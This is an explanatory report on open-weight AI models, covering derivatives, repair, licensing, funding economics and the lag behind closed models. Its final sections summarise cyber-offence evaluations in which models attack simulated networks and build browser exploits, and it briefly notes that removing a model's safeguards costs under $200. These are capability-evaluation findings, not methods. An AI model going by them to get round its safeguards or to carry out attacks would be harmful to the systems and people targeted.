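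| Type of derivative | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 94,320 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned models | 28,908 | 21% |
| Quantised copies | 9,564 | 7% |
| Other | 1,761 | 1% |

A quantised copy stores each weight less precisely to make the file smaller. This makes the model easier to run but adds no new ability.

Few models on Hugging Face have many users. According to the same August study, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 85.6% of all public models there had been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of downloads. A count of derivatives is therefore a much better measure of how many people try to build on a model than of how often they succeed. Most software projects on GitHub also attract little attention.

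Some derivative models do matter. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of 2.2 billion model downloads between 2020 and 2025, found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their dominance to independent developers, community groups and, in 2025, Chinese companies. Large companies build on other companies' weights too. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some only converted the file format or tuned the model for a particular chip.

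Nobel and colleagues would not call any of these true forks, because they think a fork needs the original training data and the freedom to change the architecture. That standard is stricter than the one for software. A software fork starts from the existing project and develops in its own direction, and a company that continues training someone else's model does the same.

Forks are less useful in two ways when developers have only the weights. A developer can't retrain the model from scratch with a particular dataset left out, for example because it contained errors or someone else's copyrighted work. It is also hard to keep a fork up to date with the original. The maintainer of a Linux fork can copy a later fix from the main project, often only a few lines. But when Alibaba trains a new Qwen model, an adapter made for the previous one generally won't work with it, so the adapter's developer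 has to train another. Nobel and colleagues are right that this is a heavy and continuing burden.

Reusing parts is harder still. A programmer can take a function for sorting names from one program and put it into another. Nobody can cut the knowledge of French out of one model and paste it into a different one. The nearest equivalent is *model merging*. Suppose two people fine-tune the same original weights w₀, one for French and one for law, and end up with w₁ and w₂. A third person can add both sets of changes to the original:

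merged weights = w₀ + a(w₁ − w₀) + b(w₂ − w₀)

where a and b set the strength of each change. This takes very little computing and sometimes yields a model with both skills. But the two sets of changes affect the same numbers and can interfere with each other, so the only way to know whether the merger worked is to test it. The method normally requires models that share the same architecture and starting weights. One of Ye and Zhou's interviewees described adapters and merging as attempts to emulate modularity. They let people work separately and combine the results, though much less reliably than with software modules.

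### One mistake, repaired in two ways

Suppose a calendar library, code that many programs use to handle dates, accepts 29 February 1900 as a real date. The year 1900 wasn't a leap year, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. Suppose an open-weight model also gives 1900 as a leap year.

A programmer can open the library, find the function that checks for leap years and see that it tests only whether the year divides by four. The programmer fixes the function in one line, adds tests for 1900 and 2000 and sends in a pull request. A maintainer then publishes a new version.

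The source of the model's mistake is much harder to find. The training data may contain many documents with the wrong date, because Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year to stay compatible with an older spreadsheet program. The model may instead have learned only half of the rule, or the developer may have trained it on faulty answers. Outsiders can find out which questions the model gets wrong, but without the training data they can only guess why. In a real example from Nobel and colleagues, some models overuse the word "delve", perhaps because of formal Nigerian English in their training data, but outsiders can't confirm that.

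They can still repair the model without knowing the cause, for example by writing a few thousand questions with correct answers about dates and training an adapter on them. This is cheap for a small model. Nobel and colleagues put the cost of stripping out a model's safeguards, a bigger change in behaviour, at under $200. The repair could go too far and make the model deny that 2000 was a leap year or get worse at something unrelated, and no set of tests can rule this out completely.

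| | Calendar library | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can find the cause? | Anyone who can read the code | Probably only the developer | Anyone able to search the training data, though a suspicious document may not be the cause |
| Who can repair it? | Any programmer | Anyone who can fine-tune the model | The same people, and also anyone who can afford to correct the data and retrain |
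| What does it cost? | Perhaps an hour's work | Often under $200 for a small model, far more for the largest | The same for fine-tuning, or up to the cost of a full training run |
| Who inherits the repair? | Every program that updates the library | People who install the adapter | The same people, plus anyone who trains a new model on the corrected data |

The last row shows the largest practical difference. Once the maintainer accepts the repair to the library, it spreads to thousands of programs whose authors may never have heard of the bug, but the repaired model reaches only people who look for it. Models already built from the original keep the mistake, and the developer's next model may too.

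The correct questions and answers would be easier to reuse than the adapter, because other people could fine-tune different models on them and the model's developer could include them in its next training run. Contributors to open models may therefore achieve more by sharing data and tests than by sharing altered weights. An application developer could also avoid the problem by having the model call the repaired calendar library whenever someone asks about a date.

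### The ordinary code around the weights

People can copy weights as freely as any other file, but running them is harder. When Meta released its first LLaMA models in 2023, its own code for running them was written for Nvidia graphics chips, which were expensive. In March of that year, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, an open-source program that ran the models on ordinary computers. It stored each weight in as few as 4 bits instead of the usual 16. This reduced a model with 7 billion weights from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5, small enough to fit in a typical laptop's memory.

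*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) analysed the 7,681 pull requests that llama.cpp's maintainers had accepted by March 2026. By then llama.cpp could run 104 families of models on 17 types of hardware. In 2024 its maintainers put the code for different types of hardware into separate folders, so that contributors could work on one without disturbing the rest. Unix had earlier benefited from the same kind of design. AMD and the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads added short pieces of code that let their chips use work originally done for Nvidia's.

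People can build on llama.cpp in all six of the ways they build on open code, because it is ordinary software. Developers also put it inside other programs, including Ollama and LM Studio, two popular tools for running models at home. A fix to llama.cpp can improve every model that runs on it. This work would have had little purpose if Meta and others had not released their weights.

The companies that release models do little of the work. Lee and colleagues studied 69 model families with at least five accepted pull requests each. The median number from the model's own developer was zero, and model developers did only 6.7% of the work overall. The project's core team and people whose employer the researchers couldn't identify did most of it. Companies have a larger role in other parts of the project. Individual contributors made about 65% of the accepted changes in the early months but only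 about 30% by 2026. By then Nvidia was making about half of the changes to one part of the code meant to work on every maker's chips, and some of those changes worked only on Nvidia's chips.

In February 2026 the core team joined Hugging Face. Lee and colleagues worry that one company now influences where people find open models and how they convert and run them. But the code remains under a permissive open-source licence, so dissatisfied users could fork it.

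Some people have already built on model weights as they build on source code. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Woohyeuk Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. They collected about 52,500 posts from March 2023 to January 2025 and closely read 134 of the most discussed. They describe how one member, tired of llama.cpp updates that broke existing set-ups, forked it to make a more stable program called KoboldCpp. Members also backed a common file format, GGUF, so that new versions of the software would stop making old model files useless.

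The forum's members also sometimes improve models together. One of them fine-tuned a model called WizardVicunaLM and explained the method, but couldn't afford to apply it to larger models. Others donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights and shared them in compressed form. This looks much more like open-source development than one would expect from the Hugging Face figures. But the volunteers were passing on and reusing a training method, and each version still needed its own training run.

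The researchers chose busy discussions from an enthusiastic community, so they probably saw more cooperation than is typical. Their examples show that volunteers can build on weights together, but not how often they do.

### The code that built the model

Siegel distinguishes the code that runs a model from the code that built it. Developers of open-weight models normally release the code that runs them, and outsiders can write their own, as Gerganov did. The training data and the code that built the model are much harder to replace. Siegel cares most about these and writes that developers are becoming more secretive about them.

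Some members of r/LocalLLaMA take the opposite view. One called the source of a language model "economically useless", because hardly anyone can afford to retrain the model, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can use the weights. Others insist that a model is open source only if people can rebuild it. The disagreement is partly about what people want to do with a model. Training data is of little use to a small company that needs a model to sort its customers' emails, but it is very useful to a university group that wants to know why models make certain mistakes, or a start-up that hopes to train a better one.

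People who can't afford to repeat the training can still use the training data. They can search it for the source of an error, check whether it contains the answers to a test, or train a small model with part of the data removed and see what changes. Nvidia publishes data and recipes for its Nemotron 3 models, according to Classmethod (2026). A recipe records how the developer prepared the data and which settings it used. Ye and Zhou recommend sharing recipes in a standard form because outsiders can read them, criticise them and reuse the good parts, whatever hardware they have.

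Even a fully open model isn't quite like open-source software, because small differences in hardware and settings can change the result of a training run. One of Ye and Zhou's interviewees considered a perfect repeat nearly impossible, but researchers can still repeat the method and check whether they get a similar model. For someone learning to build a model, the data and training code are the closest equivalent to the open programs that Siegel's generation of engineers learned from.

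## Who pays for open models, and what keeps them open?

Open-source software is built from contributed labour. An engineer can write a fix in an evening, and a project can accept as much or as little work as people offer. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) points out that software contributors give little besides their time, while training a model also requires a lot of money for hardware and energy. Artzi, whose own academic research depends on open models, asks where that money will come from.

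### What a model costs

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of that on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for smaller experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. Two Chinese developers of open-weight models, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed comparable spending when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

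| Developer | Research computing over a year | Share for final training runs | Cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs from the number of arithmetic operations each one took:

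cost = N ÷ (P × u × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

N is the number of operations, P is the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second, and u is the fraction of that maximum it achieves in practice. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, on chips with a P of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ and a u of 0.25, needs about 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu assume prices from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and, for the main stage of training, values of u from 0.15 to 0.35. The most expensive combination costs almost five times as much as the cheapest, so the estimates are rough.

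Spending has risen steeply since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although that includes running models for customers. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, in which the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Leading Chinese models may cost roughly a tenth as much to train as foreign rivals, according to Li's (2026) *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*.

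The final training run is therefore only one part of the cost of developing a model. A company that follows others can skip some of the failed experiments because it already knows what worked. It may also distil a rival's model. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't. To the extent that the explanation is true, the developers of closed models have been paying for part of the research behind open ones.

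### Why companies give weights away

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Companies that give their models away generally earn their money from something else, which is why RedMonk calls open weights a tactic rather than a business model.

The usual tactic is to make a *complement* to one's own product cheap. Complements are products that people use together, like printers and ink, so a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Suppose a company would pay up to $100,000 a year for a system that answers customers' emails, and the system needs a model and a cloud service to run it. If the model costs $60,000, the cloud provider can charge at most $40,000. If the model is free, the provider can charge up to $100,000, as far as competition allows. A cloud provider may therefore profit from training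 a model and giving it away, provided the extra sales cover the cost of training.

Nvidia sells chips, and it plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*, partly to keep developers on its hardware. Alibaba gives away Qwen models and charges for running them on its cloud. IBM publishes its Granite models and sells consulting and software to the companies that use them.

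The tactic works best for a seller with few competitors. Any cloud company can host Qwen, so Alibaba's spending on training also helps its rivals, whereas Nvidia sells a large share of the chips they all use. Even so, investors weren't sure at first that cheap models would be good for Nvidia. In January 2025, about a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a strong model, Nvidia's market value temporarily fell by more than half a trillion dollars.

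A free model can also weaken a rival that sells access. Zuckerberg wrote in his 2024 essay that selling access wasn't Meta's business, so releasing Llama didn't undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. By July 2026 the threat to closed developers was clear. The head of the software company Kong said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that use of open-weight models had surged because the flagship models were "too expensive". His account is evidence that free models can weaken closed developers, but it is harder to establish whether Meta intended this.

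Governments also fund open models, for their own reasons. According to RedMonk, China's $8 billion National AI Industry Investment Fund helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a Chinese strategy in which wide use of open models leads to improvements and then to further use. Stanford HAI judges that state support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but warns that the support may not continue. Artzi doubts that outsiders can tell how much these companies depend on it.

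Private investors also pay, hoping for profits later. Fortune (2026) reported that one Chinese developer, with revenue of $106 million the year before, was at times worth over $127 billion on the stock market. Its shares fell 40% in two days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Investors can withdraw their support much faster than a government or a profitable chip maker can.

### When other companies sell the developer's model

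A developer that lacks a profitable complement has to earn money from the model itself, and open weights make that difficult. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* summarises an October 2026 Epoch AI report on this problem. On August 26, Z.ai published the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and began selling access at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where many companies offer the same models. A day later, 12 other companies were selling access to the model. By September 15 there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Z.ai.

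Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in those 20 days. Total use of the model grew 17%, but the amount Z.ai handled fell 70%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Openness accounts for only part of that gap, since Chinese consumers also pay less for AI and few of them subscribe. An open developer can still earn a high gross margin on the customers it keeps. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's gross margin on access to its V4 models is 70% to 80%, because DeepSeek runs them very efficiently. Z.ai's margin on access to its models was 24.6% in the first half of 2026, before research costs.

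### A formal model of when to close

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out when a developer gains from openness. The current version, from November 2026, has three companies and two periods. An *incumbent* developer has the only model in the first period. A *deployer* turns the model into a product, such as a coding assistant. An *entrant* releases a rival model in the second period.

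The incumbent first chooses a high or low fee per unit of use and a level of openness, η, from zero to a fixed maximum. Openness here covers documentation, tools and legal rights as well as weights. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model, and users decide how much to use the product. In the second period, both developers announce their terms, and the deployer either stays with the incumbent or switches.

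Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, which increases use and brings in more fees. But it also makes switching easier later, because the deployer can reuse published tools and settings with the entrant's model. Experience has the opposite effect. The more the deployer has worked with the incumbent's model, the better its staff know that model's weaknesses and the less they want to start again. If Q is the amount of adaptation in the first period and k is the strength of this learning, the deployer stays when

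kQ ≥ η

It stays if what it has learned about the incumbent's model is worth at least as much as the help the rival gets from the incumbent's openness.

The incumbent then has three strategies worth considering. Xu and colleagues call them Harvest, Defend and Dominate. Putting the values from one of their illustrations into their formulas gives:

| Strength of learning (k) | Best strategy | First-period fee | Openness (η) | Adaptation (Q) | Deployer's second model |
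|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | High | 1.50, the maximum | 3.1 | The entrant's |
| 0.20 | Defend | High | 0.33 | 1.7 | The incumbent's |
| 0.25 | Dominate | Low | 1.29 | 5.1 | The incumbent's |

If experience matters little, the incumbent expects to lose the deployer, so it opens its model fully and earns what it can. If experience matters more, the incumbent can keep the deployer, but only by making the model much less open. If experience matters even more, a low fee attracts so much use that the deployer stays even though the model is fairly open. A developer is therefore most likely to close its model when customers are worth keeping but could easily leave.

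Xu and colleagues also ask what would happen if a government required full openness. An incumbent that would have kept its fee low to win loyalty can no longer keep the deployer, so it raises the fee. At k = 0.25, first-period adaptation falls from 5.1 to 3.1 even though the model is more open. Second-period adaptation rises because the entrant's model is now easier to adopt. If the loss outweighs the gain, the companies and users are worse off overall, which Xu and colleagues call an *openness trap*. With the values used here, the trap occurs only when k is above about 0.257, and their analysis stops at 0.267. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to other models.

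In the model, the incumbent collects every fee in the first period, however open it is. But 12 competitors were selling Z.ai's own AI model within a day, so the model overstates how profitable openness is for a company like Z.ai. It also leaves out income from complements such as chips, so it understates how profitable openness is for Nvidia. And it treats rival AI models as equally capable, so it can't be used to predict what a developer with a clear lead would do.

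### The record of reversals

Several developers have switched between open and closed releases more than once. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, released them nine months later and then kept GPT-3 closed. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, under a standard open-source licence but kept its flagship models closed.

Meta turned from Llama to the closed Muse Spark, but four months later, in August, it released the much smaller Muse Glimmer under a standard open-source licence. Hugging Face (2026) announced the release of Glimmer's weights on August 10, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* offers them for download, although RedMonk described them as still to come. In October, Meta released the far larger Muse Spark Open with commercial limits.

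Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones, according to the newsletter Interconnected. It has since tightened its licence terms. The 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name in their products. The licence for Kimi K3 added the separate agreement for companies that sell access, as Willison (2026) points out. Almost every sizeable cloud company is above its $20 million revenue threshold, but a company that runs K3 only for its own staff still pays nothing.

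Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from services based on K3, according to a Reuters report that 张 cites. If it succeeds, it will collect some of the kind of income that Z.ai lost to other hosts. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) quotes Goldman Sachs analysts who say other Chinese developers could follow. But courts haven't settled whether copyright covers weights, and if it doesn't, a licence based on copyright may be unenforceable. Interconnected adds that the US government can more easily prohibit a signed contract with a Chinese company than a download.

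The companies now tend to attach the fewest conditions to their smaller models:

| Developer | Standard open-source licence | Weights with commercial limits | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | None | Flagship GPT models |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer (30 billion weights) | Muse Spark Open (816 billion) | Muse Wonder |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8-Max, small version (27 billion) | Qwen 3.8-Max, large version (2.4 trillion) | Some versions offered only on its own cloud |
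| Moonshot | None | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | None at present |

This pattern makes financial sense because a small model costs less to train and takes fewer sales from the company's best product. Companies can also protect revenue by delaying the release of a model's weights. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before it released the weights, and Chinese developers typically wait 10 to 14 days, according to RedMonk. American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they release the weights at all.

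Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, explains openness as a strategy in the contest for technological leadership and expects it to remain important and perhaps spread. The events of 2026 support the prediction that it would remain important. No large developer in the table has permanently given up open weights, but each has restricted or withheld a model it considered valuable.

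### What remains after a company changes its mind

A company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. In Xu and colleagues' model, the incumbent therefore can't become less open in the second period than it was in the first. A released model can also remain useful for a long time. The conference paper *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports that people downloaded the small Llama 3.1 model about 6 million times a month in January 2026, a year and a half after its release.

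The legal right to use the files may be less durable. Tan and colleagues object that Llama's licence allows Meta to revoke it. Models also become outdated. A model lacks information about events after its training unless someone supplies it, and newer models outperform it. Outsiders can continue training an old model, as the Swiss developers of Meditron did with Llama 2, but they have to find the money themselves. A past release therefore protects people from losing a model they already depend on, but it doesn't guarantee them a newer one.

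### The case for public money

Tan and colleagues conclude that open models need public funding. They argue that companies can stop releasing weights whenever it suits them, and that weights are of little use to people who can't afford to run them. They want governments to pay for computing, data and further training as well as the first training run, and publicly accountable institutions, including universities and non-profits, to maintain the results.

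Ai2, the non-profit behind the fully open Olmo models, received pledges in 2025 of $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia. Ai2 therefore relies heavily on a company that wants to sell chips. At Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, developers describe each experiment on GitHub before they run it, and outsiders can comment or propose their own. This restores some of the collaboration that open-weight models lack, but Marin has also relied on a company, Google, for hardware.

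Switzerland's Apertus is closer to what Tan and colleagues have in mind. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on a public supercomputer and released it with its training data and code in September 2025. The non-profit Public AI Inference Utility pools donated computing from several countries so that people can use Apertus for free.

None of these is downloaded nearly as often as Llama. Olmo 3's small version had about 170,000 downloads a month when Llama 3.1's had 6 million. Some models trained on public computers for narrower uses are more popular. CLAP, which links sounds to text descriptions, had 14 million monthly downloads. It comes from LAION, a non-profit that trained its models on European public supercomputers. Downloads understate Olmo's value to researchers, who can use its data for experiments they can't do with Llama.

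One objection to public funding is that it can't match frontier budgets. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions, has access to just over 10 million chip-hours on public supercomputers. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, this computing time is worth $15 million to $30 million. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure every three to seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. Unless governments increase their support enormously, publicly funded models won't compete at the frontier.

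The comparison with smaller companies is less discouraging, since the same sum is close to what Z.ai or MiniMax spent on a year's final training runs. Yet Tan and colleagues concede that OpenEuroLLM's models are still "unremarkable" beside Qwen or DeepSeek. One likely reason is that the Chinese companies spent several times more on experiments beforehand. Researchers' pay is another large expense, which a 2024 Epoch AI study put at 29% to 49% of the cost of developing leading models. European governments also divided their computing among many national projects, none of which had enough. To match Z.ai's research computing in 2024–25, a public programme would have needed about $216 million a year plus salaries. Governments can afford that, but keeping up is getting more expensive. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, Rhodium Group expects Chinese investment in AI infrastructure to double in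 2026, to $139 billion.

Critics also expect public projects to be slow and to serve whoever has the best political connections. Tan and colleagues accept the risk but point to GPS and the physics laboratory CERN as public successes, and suggest redirecting money that governments already spend on AI. But in Xu and colleagues' economic model, a small subsidy for using a company's AI model can lead the company to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and become less open. Paying for Apertus to run on public computers avoids that problem, because no company sets a fee for the model.

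A fully open project would also leave more behind than an open-weight one if its funding ended. If Ai2 closed, another laboratory could take its data and training code, correct them and train the next Olmo.

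## How far do open models trail the best closed ones?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models that evaluators could test. Before July, American AI executives and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Some of the difference between these estimates reflects real progress, but much of it comes from how people measure the gap.

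### Measuring a lag

To measure a lag, an evaluator gives open and closed models the same test, finds the earliest closed model that did at least as well as the open one, and subtracts the release dates. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as

gap = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026. It scored 51 on an index compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The formula tells us how old GLM-5.2's level of ability was, but not how long open models would take to reach 60.

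Epoch AI combines many tests into its own index and repeated the comparison for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. The average lag was four months. Averaging over days matters because an open model falls further behind each day until someone releases a better one. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations, which is a generous standard. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag is six months.

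The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open models trailed by 8 points on average. In one week of April, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equal about seven months of progress.

### The choice of test

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also combined many tests, using a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

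p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI estimated model abilities and task difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On this scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

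The results varied widely between individual tests:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SMT 2025 | Solve school mathematics competition problems | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on part of the Chrome browser | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

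Nearly every strong model now scores above 90% on the science and mathematics tests, so those tests can't show much of a gap. PortBench is harder, and CAISI keeps it private so that developers can't train on its tasks. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, which implies a lag of at most two months. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, so the lag there was more than four months.

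Epoch AI has also seen evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. The prompt can also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

The most detailed study of AI models' hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. It covers two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest 8 normally require an expert with at least ten years in security. Each model had five attempts at each task.

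GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps in sequence and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best at hacking. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. A model with enough hacking skill may also get stuck because it plans badly over a long attack.

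GLM-5.2's lag therefore ranges from under two months to almost seven, depending on who measured it and on what:

| Measurement | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | At most 2 months |
| yaroslavvb, general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
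| AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The developer's own figure is the lowest, and other evaluations mostly fall in the upper part of this range. CAISI found V4-Pro about eight months behind across several fields, according to Signal and Syntax. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity for Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3.

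### How hard the model works

Models usually do better if they can produce more text while working on a problem. Evaluators measure this text in *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers let it use 10 million tokens on the tasks it had failed, it could complete half of the tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours.

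On that measure, the abilities of the best models had been doubling every 5.7 months. The larger token budget was therefore equivalent to about ten months of progress, while the open model GLM-5 trailed the closed frontier by only 5.7 months. An evaluator could erase or double a lag of that size by giving one side a larger budget. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that all of Kimi K3's published scores come from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than its closed rivals do in similar tests.

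AISI gave all the models the same token limits. It also repeated the comparison on narrow tasks with more tasks and a limit 20 times as high, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. But it made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

Models given the same token limit can cost very different amounts to run. At the developers' list prices, one attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For $85, someone could run V4-Pro 71 times, which would help on tasks where it sometimes succeeds, but not where it always gets stuck at the same step.

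### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to have closed the gap when it appeared on July 16, 2026. Axios reported that people comparing websites built by different models preferred K3's to those of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), K3 also scored 88.3 against Sol's 88.8 on a test of command-line work. But it trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional tasks graded by experts. On the usual Elo scale, that means the graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

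K3 was much further behind in hacking. The British and American institutes tested it jointly in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The most serious attack on that test lets the attacker run any code on the target. K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in 20 on average.

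On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack test, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable closed model completed it in seven of ten. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, K3 would need about 12 attempts for a 70% chance of at least one success. thezvi guessed that K3 was six months behind overall, and at least four months.

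Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the two models are best regarded as level.

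Moonshot began offering K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. The lag is about four months if measured to October and five if measured to November, when people could run the model themselves. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same since July. Neither model could complete the hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have.

The newest general comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), found K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

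### What a constant lag can hide

A lag of four months means more when models are improving quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open models trail by 4.4 months and that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The closed models' advantage is then

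2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

so closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. With the same lag, the ratio becomes 2^(4.4 ÷ 3.6), or about 2.3.

Suppose the best closed model has a time horizon of 12 hours today, roughly what Mozilla gives for Opus 4.6, and the lag stays at 4.4 months:

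| Doubling time | Closed and open today | Closed and open in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 12 hours and 6.9 hours | 54 hours and 31 hours |
| 3.6 months | 12 hours and 5.1 hours | 121 hours and 52 hours |

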